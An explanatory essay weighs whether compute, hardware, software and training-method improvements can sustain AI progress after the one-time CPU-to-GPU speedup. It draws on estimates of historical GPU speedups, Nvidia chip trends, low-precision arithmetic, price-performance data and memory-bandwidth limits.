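# Whether compute, data and software can keep improving AI after the one-time gain from GPUs

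## The question and the terms needed to judge it

Deep learning is a way of building AI by training neural networks, which consist of many connected units that do simple arithmetic, on examples instead of programming them with rules. Researchers had known the basic methods for decades before the field took off between about 2010 and 2012, when they moved training from central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run ordinary software, to graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed to draw images in video games. This made training tens of times faster. The switch can happen only once, so some writers conclude that progress must slow unless another gain of about a hundredfold comes from elsewhere.

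A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set by training. To train a language model, the software takes a stretch of text, has the network compute a probability for every possible next word, and compares the result with the actual next word. The loss measures how bad the prediction was. It is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct word, so a probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69 and one eighth gives about 2.08. The software then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over billions or trillions of words.

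Almost all of this work consists of multiplying grids of numbers. Engineers measure it in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and they rate chips in FLOP/s, the number done per second. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it. A chip that sustains 10^15 FLOP/s needs about eleven and a half days to do 10^21 FLOP. These quantities vary so widely that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a difference of two orders of magnitude is a hundredfold. GPUs suit the work because most of the multiplications do not depend on one another, so a GPU can do thousands of them at once, while a CPU can do only a few.

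### The argument from a one-time gain

The switch to GPUs could happen only once, but the strongest version of the argument includes two further reasons to expect smaller improvements. First, the switch removed a gross mismatch between the arithmetic and the machine, so engineers can now only refine what remains, which brings smaller gains. Second, each further step in quality takes many times more compute than the one before, so even if the gains stayed constant, they would improve quality less and less.

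In the first part of a 2023 essay on diminishing returns in machine learning, posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, Brian Chau credits most of the hardware gain to parallel processing and little of it to Moore's law, the long trend towards packing more transistors onto a chip. He also describes a second gain, from low-level software. Programmers write in languages such as Python, and other programs translate their code into instructions that the chip can execute. This automatic translation often produces orders of magnitude more instructions than an expert would write by hand. During the 2010s engineers cut much of this waste by hand-tuning kernels, the short programs that each carry out one common operation on a GPU, and Google also built chips solely for machine learning.

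Chau compares the old arrangement to a nuclear power plant that spends all its output on a giant flashlight, which shines on solar panels that feed the public grid. Removing the flashlight saves an enormous amount of energy, but it can happen only once. After that, he writes, kernel tuning "has exhausted its low-hanging fruit". A senior engineer may write a slightly faster kernel than a junior one, but that difference is tiny compared with the gap between either engineer and the automatic translator.

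The remaining option is to buy more hardware, for which Chau cited cost estimates from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. A model with one trillion parameters would cost about $300 million to train. One with ten trillion would cost about $30 billion, a hundred times as much, and would take more than two years even on a million of the GPUs then in common use. Chau concluded that AI progress was slowing or close to it, and that the methods behind it had stagnated or would probably do so within ten years. Chau put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2043 at below 5 per cent, where the term means AI able to do nearly all economically valuable work at roughly human cost.

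Tim Dettmers, in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), explains why AI progress would become more expensive once GPUs stop improving, a link that Chau's essay lacks. Dettmers is known for methods of storing a model's numbers in fewer bits, and he holds that GPU performance per unit of cost peaked around 2018. The later improvements were, in his account, features that can each be added only once, such as going from 16 bits per number to 8 and then to 4. He also expects refinements to disappoint, because an idea that builds on another overlaps with it, so the two together give less than the sum of their separate gains. He argues that steady improvement in AI takes exponentially growing resources. As long as GPUs also improved exponentially, the two trends cancelled, and labs paid roughly linear costs for linear progress. Without that improvement, the labs face the exponential cost directly. In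 December 2025 he expected scaling to keep working for one or two more years.

A reader who commented on Chau's essay went through the same drivers and found no strong evidence of a barrier in any of them. The commenter saw no argument for the claim about exhausted kernels, and suggested that AI programming assistants might soon write kernels. By the commenter's figures, the computing speed that a dollar buys had doubled every two or three years for nearly two decades. Better training methods were also halving the compute needed for a given result every 9 or 16 months, depending on the estimate. If both trends held, together they would give a hundredfold gain in roughly four to six years without any growth in spending. The commenter still thought a slowdown possible, "perhaps even likely", but had made too many wrong predictions of this kind to be confident in another.

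The near-term part of Chau's forecast was wrong. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks the time horizon of new models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that it completes half the time. Time horizons kept rising exponentially through 2025, at a rate in line with the earlier trend. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI had by then, among other things, proved a result about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Chau's ten years run until 2033, so his longer-term claim is still open. To judge how long the gains since 2023 can last, we need to know what produced them.

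### Effective compute

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. The first part of Chau's essay deals with hardware and kernels, while the reply brings in money and training methods as well. A single identity holds all of them:

effective compute = spending × price-performance × utilisation × compute-equivalent gain

Spending is the money that goes into hardware for a training run. Price-performance is the computing speed that one dollar of hardware buys. Spending multiplied by price-performance gives the peak speed of the whole installation. No real job reaches that peak, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Utilisation is the share of the peak that the job achieves. The last factor, compute-equivalent gain, measures improvements in training methods. If a new method reaches the same loss with a third of the compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 3, and adopting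 it helps a lab as much as tripling its hardware.

Suppose a lab doubles its spending, buys chips that give 1.5 times the speed per dollar, raises utilisation from 30 to 40 per cent and adopts that new method. Its effective compute rises twelvefold (2 × 1.5 × 1.33 × 3), though no single change gave more than a factor of three. The simplest answer to the demand for another hundredfold gain is that it need not come from one source.

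Longer training runs count as spending in the identity, because running the same chips for twice as long doubles the training compute, and a lab that rents its chips pays by the hour. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models, split the growth in training compute of leading models since 2018 into faster chips (1.41 times a year), more chips (1.69) and longer runs (1.53). Faster chips don't necessarily improve price-performance, since a chip that is twice as fast at twice the price provides the same compute per dollar. Epoch AI also found utilisation rising by about 1.1 times a year, based on only 22 models.

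Utilisation is the only factor with a hard ceiling. A job running at 40 per cent of peak can gain at most a factor of 2.5. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Dan Fu, who leads work on kernels at the cloud company, responded to the claim of a hardware wall by arguing that developers vastly underuse their chips and that designing software and hardware together would bring the next order of magnitude. Utilisation alone could provide a tenfold gain only for jobs running at 10 per cent of peak or less, so for better-run jobs some of that gain would have to come from the other factors.

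The factors also depend on one another. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that the largest improvements in method save more compute in larger training runs. If that is right, some of the apparent progress in methods comes from steady spending, and a halt in spending would slow the last factor as well as the first. Multiplying the four trends as if they were independent would then overestimate progress after one of them stops.

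### Jumps and growth rates

A jump multiplies the level of effective compute once, while a growth rate multiplies it every year. If a field's effective compute grows 1.5 times a year and the field gets a single thirtyfold gain, that gain is worth a little over eight years of ordinary growth. The field keeps the lead permanently, but the year after the jump it is again growing at 1.5 times a year. Anyone who averaged over the two years around the jump would have measured growth of about eight times a year and forecast far too much. The one-time-gain argument is correct that growth should fall back to the underlying rate, but that rate need not be low. Predicting a slowdown below it requires the further premise that the other sources of growth are running out.

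Repeated jumps can average out to a yearly rate. A tenfold gain every four years, for example, averages 1.78 times a year. On a logarithmic chart, these jumps would appear as steps, but because labs adopt each new method gradually, the steps blur into what looks like a straight line. Something like this may have happened with training methods. Existing estimates describe their improvement as a steady yearly rate, yet Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the gain they estimate for 2017 to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: a new network design, the transformer, and a better balance between model size and amount of data.

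Tadepalli (2026) writes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, "Each idea can only be found once." Removing duplicate text from training data was a one-time gain, and so was the rebalancing of model size and data, just like the earlier move to GPUs. Whether AI can keep improving therefore depends on how fast new improvements arrive, how large they are and what it costs to find them.

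The futurist Ray Kurzweil turned the pattern into a law, in which each technology follows an S-curve, rising exponentially and then levelling off, while the succession of technologies keeps rising in what he called a "cascade of S-curves". *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) recounts how he extended this law back to the founding of the universe. That is a good reason to be wary of using it to forecast, and a series of past S-curves doesn't guarantee that another will follow.

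Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, show what happens if the next breakthrough fails to come. They multiply together a fixed number of S-curves that take off at evenly spaced times. The product grows exponentially until the first curve levels off. Its growth rate then falls each time another curve flattens, and growth stops when the last one has flattened. With only a few noisy data points, the middle stretch is hard to tell from a true exponential. They fitted a version with two curves, one for basic language models and one for models trained to reason at length, to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models. In this fit, the first curve was steepest in November 2024 and the second in June 2026, with a plateau to follow unless a new breakthrough came. They offered this as a plausible alternative to the exponential, not a firm forecast. In late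 October 2026, Tadepalli still reported that time horizons were doubling every four to seven months.

A large jump spread over several years looks like a higher growth rate while it lasts. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. Its reason is that labs have been moving compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and the training software adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Reinforcement learning's share of the budget can rise quickly from a small base, but only until that share is sizable.

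To turn a growth rate into a waiting time, let effective compute grow by a factor g each year. After n years it has grown by g^n, and setting that equal to 100 gives

n = ln 100 / ln g

where ln 100 is about 4.6. A hundredfold gain takes about 11 years at 1.5 times a year, about 4 years at 3 times and about 3 years at 5 times. These rates are illustrations, and the answer is most sensitive where growth is slow. For price-performance, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses 1.3 times a year where Genewein and colleagues use 1.5, and that small difference moves the hundredfold from 11 years to more than 17. For training methods, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, which means anything from two and a half years to almost seven.

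Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get growth of about 11 times a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes just under two years. It would take about three years if investment stopped growing while hardware and algorithms kept improving at the same rates, and about eleven years if algorithms also stopped improving.

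## What moving from CPUs to GPUs gave deep learning

The call for another hundredfold gain assumes that GPUs gave roughly a hundredfold gain the first time. Published measurements of the speedup range from under 3 times to almost 200 times, and most of that variation comes from differences in the CPU programs used for comparison.

### Why neural networks suit GPUs

Each unit in a basic neural network multiplies every number it receives by a parameter, called a weight, and adds up the results. Take a layer of two units and two images, each described by three numbers:

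| | Image A: (1, 2, 4) | Image B: (3, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1, weights (2, 1, 0) | 2×1 + 1×2 + 0×4 = 4 | 2×3 + 1×1 + 0×1 = 7 |
| Unit 2, weights (1, −1, 3) | 1×1 − 1×2 + 3×4 = 11 | 1×3 − 1×1 + 3×1 = 5 |

This is a matrix multiplication. One grid of numbers holds the weights, another holds the images, and their product holds the four results. No result depends on another, so four processors could compute them all at once. A real layer may have thousands of units and process a hundred or more examples together, which gives hundreds of thousands of independent results. Training adds two more matrix multiplications per layer, one to find how each weight should change and one to pass the error back to the previous layer.

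Multiplying large matrices also reuses data. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the ordinary method takes about two billion operations on only two million numbers, and each number is used in a thousand multiplications. This reuse helps because chips do arithmetic much faster than they fetch numbers from memory.

*Debunking the 100X GPU vs. CPU Myth* (Lee, Kim et al., 2010) describes how CPUs and GPUs use their transistors differently. Intel's Core i7-960, a CPU, has four cores running at 3.2 billion cycles a second. Much of each core consists of circuits that predict the next instruction, reorder instructions to avoid waiting, and store recent data nearby. These circuits make a single task run fast, but they take up so much room that only a few cores fit on the chip. Nvidia's GTX 280, a GPU, has 240 simple arithmetic units running at 1.3 billion cycles a second. The units work in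 groups of eight that carry out the same instruction on different data. When one batch of work has to wait for memory, the group switches to another.

At their peaks, the CPU does 102 billion FLOP/s and the GPU does between 311 and 933 billion, depending on the mix of operations. The GPU also moves data to and from its memory about 4.4 times as fast. So if programmers used both chips equally well, the GPU should be about 3 to 9 times as fast on arithmetic. Any larger speedup needs another explanation, such as special-purpose circuits on the GPU or a CPU program that leaves most of the chip's capacity unused.

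### The experiments of 2006 to 2013

Early attempts to use GPUs gained little. Until 2007, programmers had to express every computation as a series of graphics operations. Convolutional networks slide small grids of weights over an image to look for the same pattern everywhere. In *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (2006), Chellapilla, Puri and Simard rearranged this sliding into one large matrix multiplication, a method that Caffe, a popular deep learning program of the 2010s, also used. With a well-tuned library, the rearranged version ran 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast as the original on a CPU. On a GPU it ran 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast as the original CPU version, so the GPU itself added only about a third more speed.

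In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let people program its GPUs in a language much like C. Two years later, *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) compared a GTX 280 GPU with a dual-core CPU on deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time from unlabelled data. The CPU program used the faster of two highly optimised libraries. The GPU was 12.9 times as fast on the smallest layer and 72.6 times as fast on the largest, which had 45 million weights. For that layer, training on a million examples took 29 minutes instead of almost 35 hours. Earlier papers had mostly used networks of this kind with one to four million parameters, and a GPU could now train one with 100 million in about a day.

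They got this speed partly by keeping all the weights on the graphics card and sending training examples over in large chunks, because moving data between the card and the computer's main memory was often the biggest bottleneck. The speedup was about tenfold on a different design, in which each unit took input from only a small patch of the image, because the work broke up into many small matrices.

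The same spring, Krizhevsky (2009) reported in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA* that the convolutions in a small image classifier ran 125 to 150 times as fast on a GPU as on a dual-core CPU. Convolutions took up 90 per cent of the training time.

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, used the extra speed to train a large but plain neural network with a decades-old method. They tested it on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits for which other researchers had been building increasingly elaborate systems. On each pass through the training data, they showed the network a freshly distorted copy of every digit. Their best network, with 12 million weights, misread 0.35 per cent of the 10,000 test digits, compared with 0.39 per cent for the best earlier method. Training took 114.5 hours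 on a GTX 280 GPU. The main training routines ran 40 times as fast as on the CPU, so the run would have taken about six months without the GPU.

AlexNet brought GPU training to wide attention in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained this convolutional network on 1.2 million labelled photographs for the annual ImageNet contest, which gave programs five guesses to name the main object in a picture. AlexNet failed on 15.3 per cent of the test images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 cards, and the team wrote that the network's size was limited mainly by the cards' memory and by how long they were willing to wait for training to finish. The result also depended on the 1.2 million labelled images and on new ways to keep such a large network from memorising them.

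A year later, Coates, Huval and colleagues trained networks with a billion parameters in a couple of days on three servers with twelve GPUs in total (*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, 2013). Google had used 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores for networks of that size. This compares two whole systems, so it doesn't measure the speedup per chip, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that the speedup was enormous. The three servers also had much faster connections between them. Coates and colleagues calculated that copying a large network's parameters over ordinary Ethernet would take at least eight seconds, while the GPU needed only milliseconds of arithmetic per image.

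### How large the speedup was

Lee and colleagues, who all worked at Intel, tuned 14 common computations for both a Core i7-960 CPU and a GTX 280 GPU. On average the GPU was only 2.5 times as fast. It was 3.9 times as fast at matrix multiplication and 2.8 times as fast at convolution, the two tasks closest to neural networks, while the CPU was faster at sorting and at one physics task. These figures favour the GPU because they leave out the time to move data onto the card. Lee and colleagues attributed the much larger speedups others had claimed to comparing fast GPUs with weak CPUs, and carefully tuned GPU code with untuned CPU code.

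Krizhevsky's numbers fit the second complaint. A speedup is the product of two ratios:

speedup = (GPU peak ÷ CPU peak) × (GPU utilisation ÷ CPU utilisation)

The image and filter sizes that Krizhevsky gives imply that the GPU was doing about 244 billion FLOP/s on the slower of the two main convolutions. The CPU was 125 times slower, so it did about 2 billion. A dual-core chip of that type could reach about 38 billion, so the CPU program used roughly 5 per cent of the chip's peak speed. Intel's matrix multiplication reached 92 per cent of peak speed on Intel's own chip. A CPU program that efficient would have cut Krizhevsky's speedup from 125 times to about 7.

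Even a tuned library doesn't guarantee a fair baseline. Timings from Raina and colleagues suggest that their speedups were higher on large layers mostly because the CPU became less efficient, although they credited the GPU, which works most efficiently on large matrices. From the second-smallest layer they tested to the next one up, the number of weights grew by a factor of 8.8. GPU time grew by a factor of 7.5 and CPU time by a factor of 31. Had the CPU kept its earlier speed per weight, the speedup on the largest layer would have been about 19 instead of 73.

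A GPU's measured advantage over a CPU depends partly on how well the CPU program is written. *Improving the speed of neural networks on CPUs*, a Google paper by Vanhoucke, Senior and Mao, shows this by improving only the CPU program and keeping the network and the machine fixed. The network recognised speech, and the paper reports how long it took to process one second of sound. The GPU needed 0.02 seconds when it handled 128 slices of sound at a time. A plain CPU program needed 3.89 seconds, about 195 times as long. Using the chip's instructions for doing four operations at once reduced this to 1.36 seconds, or 68 times as long as the GPU. Storing most numbers in 8 bits and handling a few slices together reduced it to 0.36 seconds, or 18 times as long, though the GPU program didn't use 8-bit numbers. When the GPU had to handle one slice at a time, the best CPU program was slightly faster.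 These timings are for running a trained network, which is less work than training one.

| Comparison | CPU program | GPU speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Vanhoucke and colleagues | Plain | 195 |
| Krizhevsky | Own equivalent code | 125–156 |
| Raina and colleagues, fully connected layers | Tuned library | 13–73 |
| Vanhoucke and colleagues | Hand-tuned, 8-bit, small batches | 18 |
| Lee and colleagues, matrix multiplication | Tuned by the chip's maker | 3.9 |

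Intel's own figure is probably too low. The company sold CPUs, so it had an interest in the result, and the blogger mrb objected in *Debunking Intel's Attempt to Debunk the GPU Performance Myth* that it had compared a recent CPU with a GPU that was two years old and two generations behind. Lee and colleagues got 364 billion FLOP/s in matrix multiplication from that GPU, the GTX 280. Coates and colleagues measured 1,221 billion on an overclocked GTX 580, the model that trained AlexNet. That made the newer card 13 times as fast as the same Intel CPU. But CPUs were also improving, and in 2011 Intel doubled the arithmetic that each core could do per cycle.

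The evidence therefore supports two ranges for the speedup. With well-optimized programs on both chips, a GPU did the matrix arithmetic of a neural network about 4 to 13 times as fast as a CPU of the same period, and this part of the gain required a new kind of chip. In practice, laboratories gained about 10 to 70 times by switching to GPUs, because nobody had put comparable effort into optimizing their CPU software. If the speedup for AlexNet was 10 times, one training run would have taken about two months on two CPUs, and if it was 70 times, about a year. The team had to retrain the network many times to get it right.

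### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at Google, named the wider pattern in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). An idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Hooker's main example is the neural network. By the end of the 1980s researchers had convolutional networks and the training method that AlexNet later used, but the computers of the time were poorly suited to them, and most of the field worked on other approaches for another two decades.

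In 2005, engineers looking for machine learning methods to run on GPUs chose neural networks. They ruled out decision trees, support vector machines and several other leading methods because these needed too much access to memory.

Researchers then changed their networks to suit the chips. Krizhevsky trimmed a 33-by-33 grid of outputs to 32 by 32, a size that GPUs process more efficiently. Coates and colleagues' first program reached only 300 billion FLOP/s on cards capable of more than a trillion. To speed it up, they rearranged the network so that whole blocks of units took input from the same patch of the image, without claiming that this was a better way to learn. The change turned the work into ordinary matrix multiplications, and the main computations then ran at 700 to 890 billion FLOP/s.

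The transformer, the design behind today's language models, also owes part of its success to how well it suits GPUs. Earlier recurrent networks read a text one word at a time, and each step had to wait for the result of the last. During training, a transformer processes all the words of a passage at once. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper that introduced the design, gave this parallelism as one of its main advantages. Nobody knows how much of its lead the transformer would keep on hardware that favoured step-by-step work, because no such hardware has been built at a comparable scale.

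By Hooker's argument, another jump is possible, because neural networks went twenty years without a suitable chip and some other method may lack one now. But finding that method has become harder, since chipmakers now design for matrix multiplication and a rival has to beat networks that run on hardware made for them. In 2019 a group at Rice University tried an alternative called SLIDE, a program that trains neural networks but skips the units likely to stay inactive. On one task, SLIDE on 44 CPU cores trained a network 3.5 times as fast as the standard method on a leading GPU. Few others adopted it, partly because it only works for networks in which most units stay inactive.

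### The jump and the faster trend

Training compute began growing faster around the switch to GPUs and was still growing at the faster rate in 2022, whereas after a one-time jump, growth would soon have returned to its old rate. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated the training compute of 123 milestone systems published since 1952. Up to 2010, it doubled about every 21 months (growing about 1.5 times a year), close to Moore's law. From 2010 to 2022, it doubled about every 6 months (about 4.3 times a year). They found no noticeable break in the level of compute when the switch happened.

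That doesn't rule out a 10-fold or even 70-fold jump. The estimate for the years before 2010 rests on only 19 systems, and the line fitted to 2010–2016 explains only about half of the variation among systems from those years, so a jump of that size could go unnoticed in the scatter. Laboratories also switched to GPUs gradually, which would make the jump harder to see. The change in slope is harder to dismiss because it lasted twelve years.

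On the trend line fitted by Sevilla and colleagues, training compute grew by a factor of about 60 million between 2010 and 2022. The old trend would have given a factor of about 110. If researchers used the whole one-time speedup from GPUs for larger training runs, it contributed another factor of 10 to 70. Neither the old trend nor the switch to GPUs explains the remaining factor of roughly 8,000 to 55,000.

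Part of the remainder came from improvements in GPUs themselves. Raina and colleagues had noted in 2009 that power limits were holding back the speed of a single CPU core, and that further gains had to come from adding cores. GPUs already had many small cores, and video game sales were funding their improvement. The threefold gain in matrix multiplication speed from the GTX 280 to the overclocked GTX 580 took little more than two years.

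Most of the rest came from higher spending. Once AlexNet had shown that larger networks won contests, companies had a reason to buy many GPUs and run them for longer. Sevilla and colleagues found a separate group of very large models from late 2015, starting with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, that used about a hundred times as much compute as the main trend. They attributed this to the budgets of large corporations, though they weren't confident that the two groups were distinct. Epoch AI's figures for the years since 2018 are consistent with this explanation, because faster chips account for only about a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale.

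## How chips have improved since, and how fully software uses them

Nvidia's own figure for the progress of its chips is a thousandfold in eight years. People call this trend Huang's law, after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. It starts with the P100, a data-centre GPU of 2016 that did 19 trillion FLOP/s, and ends with the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 trillion. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, object that these speeds count different things. The P100 was multiplying 16-bit numbers and the B200 4-bit numbers, and the B200's figure also assumes that half of the numbers are zeros, which the chip skips. The thousandfold splits roughly like this:

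| Change | Factor | Room for more |
|---|---|---|
| First units built for matrix multiplication (V100, 2017) | 6.6 | Very little |
| Smaller transistors, bigger matrix units and more power, 2017 to 2024 | 10 | Yes, at rising cost |
| Two dies in a package instead of one | 2 | Yes, but every die costs money |
| 4 bits per number instead of 16 | 4 | Two more halvings at most |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | Little |

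The second row comes closest to an ordinary growth rate. A tenfold increase over seven years is about 39 per cent a year, and part of that came from chips that draw more electricity.

### Where the speed came from

An ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, each of which does 64 multiplications and 64 additions per cycle to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of numbers and add a third.

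Most of the saving comes from spreading overhead over more steps, because a chip has to fetch and decode every instruction and move the numbers into place. Suppose this overhead takes as much work as 20 multiply-and-add steps. With one step per instruction, each step then takes 21 units of work, counting the step itself as one. With 64 steps per instruction, each takes about 1.3 units, a 16-fold improvement. With 1,024, each takes 1.02, a further gain of only 29 per cent, and less than 2 per cent is left to save. The figure of 20 is made up, but any other figure gives the same pattern of one large gain followed by small ones. Later Tensor Cores work on larger grids, so Nvidia has already made some of these smaller gains.

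Nvidia also made room on its chips by removing circuitry for 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific programs need. Its chips have become slower at this arithmetic since the H100 of 2022. AMD's best chip of 2025 is 63 times as fast at it as Nvidia's B300 of the same year. The B300 has little 64-bit circuitry left to remove, so Nvidia can free little more space this way.

Smaller transistors are the oldest and most often repeated source of improvement. But the machines that print circuits can expose only a limited area at once, and Nvidia's dies (the single pieces of silicon that carry the circuits) had grown close to that limit. So in its 2024 Blackwell generation, Nvidia put two dies in one package and joined them with a link fast enough that software treats them as one GPU.

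Engineers can repeat this with four dies or eight, but doing so raises the speed of a package much more than the speed per dollar, because twice the silicon costs roughly twice as much to make and needs roughly twice the power. Using smaller dies does reduce waste. With an average of one defect per ten square centimetres, about 45 per cent of dies of eight square centimetres have no defects, compared with about 67 per cent of dies half that size. Even this gain is smaller than it looks, because Nvidia already sells many flawed dies with the broken parts switched off. The H100's die has 18,432 ordinary cores, and Nvidia sells it with 16,896 or 14,592 of them working.

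### Why lower precision runs out

Halving the number of bits in each number usually doubles a chip's speed and halves the memory each number takes up. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, for a factor of eight. Only two more halvings are possible, to 2 bits and then to 1, for another factor of four. Even if a network with one-bit numbers worked as well as one of the same size with 16-bit numbers, reducing precision below 4 bits could not supply another order of magnitude.

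The practical limit probably comes sooner. A number stored in b bits can take at most 2^b values, so 16 bits allow 65,536 and 4 bits allow 16. In the usual 4-bit format, the positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. To fit a network's parameters to so few values, the chip handles them in small blocks, each with its own scale factor. For example, a block might contain 0.11, −0.32, 0.02 and 0.60. Dividing them by a scale factor of 0.1 gives 1.1, −3.2, 0.2 and 6, which round to 1, −3, 0 and 6. Multiplying by the scale factor again gives 0.10, −0.30, 0 and 0.60. The smallest number has become zero, while the other three are still close to their original values.

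The scale factors take up space too. In Nvidia's version, 16 numbers share one 8-bit scale, so each 4-bit number occupies 4.5 bits. With the same blocks, 2-bit numbers would reduce memory use by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2, and 1-bit numbers by a factor of 3 instead of 4. Smaller blocks would keep more accuracy but need more scales. Dettmers thinks that chipmakers have already adopted the best combinations, and that any further change will either save memory but reduce speed, or increase speed but use more memory.

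### What a dollar of hardware buys

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025 and fitted an exponential trend to each specification.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 1.43 years |
| 32-bit speed | 51% | 1.67 years |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.29 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 years |
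| Price at release | 15% | 5.03 years |
| Power | 5% | 15 years |

Prices and power rose faster at the top of the range. Each year's best chip cost 23 per cent more than the previous year's, and its power rose from 171 watts in 2007 to 1,100 watts in 2025. Across all the chips, 16-bit speed per dollar grew by 41 per cent a year. Prices are the weakest part of the data, because Nvidia publishes no official prices for its top chips, and Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of the GPUs out of the per-dollar trends.

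Part of the 41 per cent annual growth in speed per dollar came from a jump in 2016 and 2017, when, by their account, hardware for 16-bit numbers and then Tensor Cores together raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. Over 18 years, growth of 41 per cent a year multiplies speed per dollar by about 470. Without the tenfold jump, speed per dollar would have risen about 47-fold, or 24 per cent a year. An older Epoch AI dataset points to a similar underlying rate. It covers 470 GPUs from several makers, released between 2006 and 2021, and measures them all at 32-bit precision. Their speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, which is growth of 33 per cent a year.

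Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance for the money, after inflation, grew by about 49 per cent a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 36 to 66 per cent. It divided the total performance of the chips sold in each quarter by the amount spent on them. It measured performance as speed multiplied by the number of bits used for each number, so a chip that runs twice as fast only because it uses half the bits scores no better.

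Performance per dollar grew very unevenly. It rose about 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year. In the third quarter of 2024, 71 per cent of spending still went on the H100 and its close relative, the H200. By the end of 2025, 79 per cent went on Blackwell chips. Average performance per dollar rises sharply while buyers switch to a new generation, then stays nearly flat until the next one arrives. The series covers three years and only one such switch, which is too little to establish a growth rate. It stops at the end of 2025 because sales estimates for 2026 are incomplete.

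Comparing individual chips avoids this problem, and it shows that Dettmers's claim that GPUs peaked in performance per cost around 2018 is wrong, at least for arithmetic. On Epoch AI's scale of performance per dollar, where an H100 at its 2025 price scores 1, the A100 from 2020 scores about 0.65 and the GB200 from late 2024 scores 1.76. That is a 2.7-fold increase in about four years, starting two years after the supposed peak. Dettmers lists features that came afterwards or ran out quickly: 16-bit arithmetic, Tensor Cores, stacked memory, a unit that moves data in the background, 8-bit arithmetic and 4-bit arithmetic. The A100 already had the first three, and the scale doesn't count gains from using fewer bits.

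But he is right that they slowed down. Epoch AI puts the GB300, the newest Nvidia chip in its data, at 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100. That implies a roughly tenfold gain in the four years between the P100 and the A100. Growth therefore fell from nearly 80 per cent a year before the A100 to about 28 per cent after it. At the slower rate, a hundredfold gain takes more than 18 years.

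The GB300 fits Dettmers's account rather well. It scores 2.33, a third more than the GB200. Nvidia gave this generation extra 4-bit circuitry, and the closely related B300 does 4-bit arithmetic 3.1 times as fast as 8-bit arithmetic, instead of the usual 2 times. Multiplying speed by the number of bits cancels a twofold advantage but not one this large. Based on its 8-bit speed, the GB300 would score only about 1.5, less than the GB200.

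Some of the price is profit, which competition could reduce. Google's TPU v6e, a chip built for machine learning, scores 5.9. The comparison favours Google because Epoch AI counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin. Still, it suggests that if that margin shrank, buyers could get about twice as much computing for their money without any new technology. AMD's best chip had a fifth of the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best in 2017 but was 12 per cent faster in 2025. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that this is enough to make many customers switch, largely because Nvidia's software is ahead. A price cut would in any case be another one-time gain.

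### The memory bottleneck

Chips reach these speeds only if their arithmetic units always have numbers to work on. The numbers come from memory chips beside the processor, and the amount of data this memory can deliver per second is called its bandwidth. In the trends above, 16-bit speed grew by 62 per cent a year and bandwidth by only 23 per cent. To keep the whole chip busy, a program therefore has to do about a third more arithmetic each year with every number it fetches.

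The speed a program can reach is the smaller of two limits:

speed = min(peak speed, bandwidth × FLOP per byte fetched)

The P100 could do 19 trillion FLOP/s and fetch 0.73 trillion bytes per second, so a program had to do about 26 FLOP for each byte fetched to keep the chip busy. The B300 does about 2,250 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and fetches 8 trillion bytes per second, so a program now has to do about 280 FLOP per byte.

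Large matrix multiplications easily meet this threshold. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ FLOP. Reading both and writing the result moves 3n² numbers, or 6n² bytes at two bytes each, which makes n/3 FLOP per byte. The matrices had to be about 80 by 80 to meet the threshold on a P100, and have to be about 840 by 840 on a B300. Training usually uses matrices at least that large, but it also includes many steps, such as adding two matrices, that do very little arithmetic per number.

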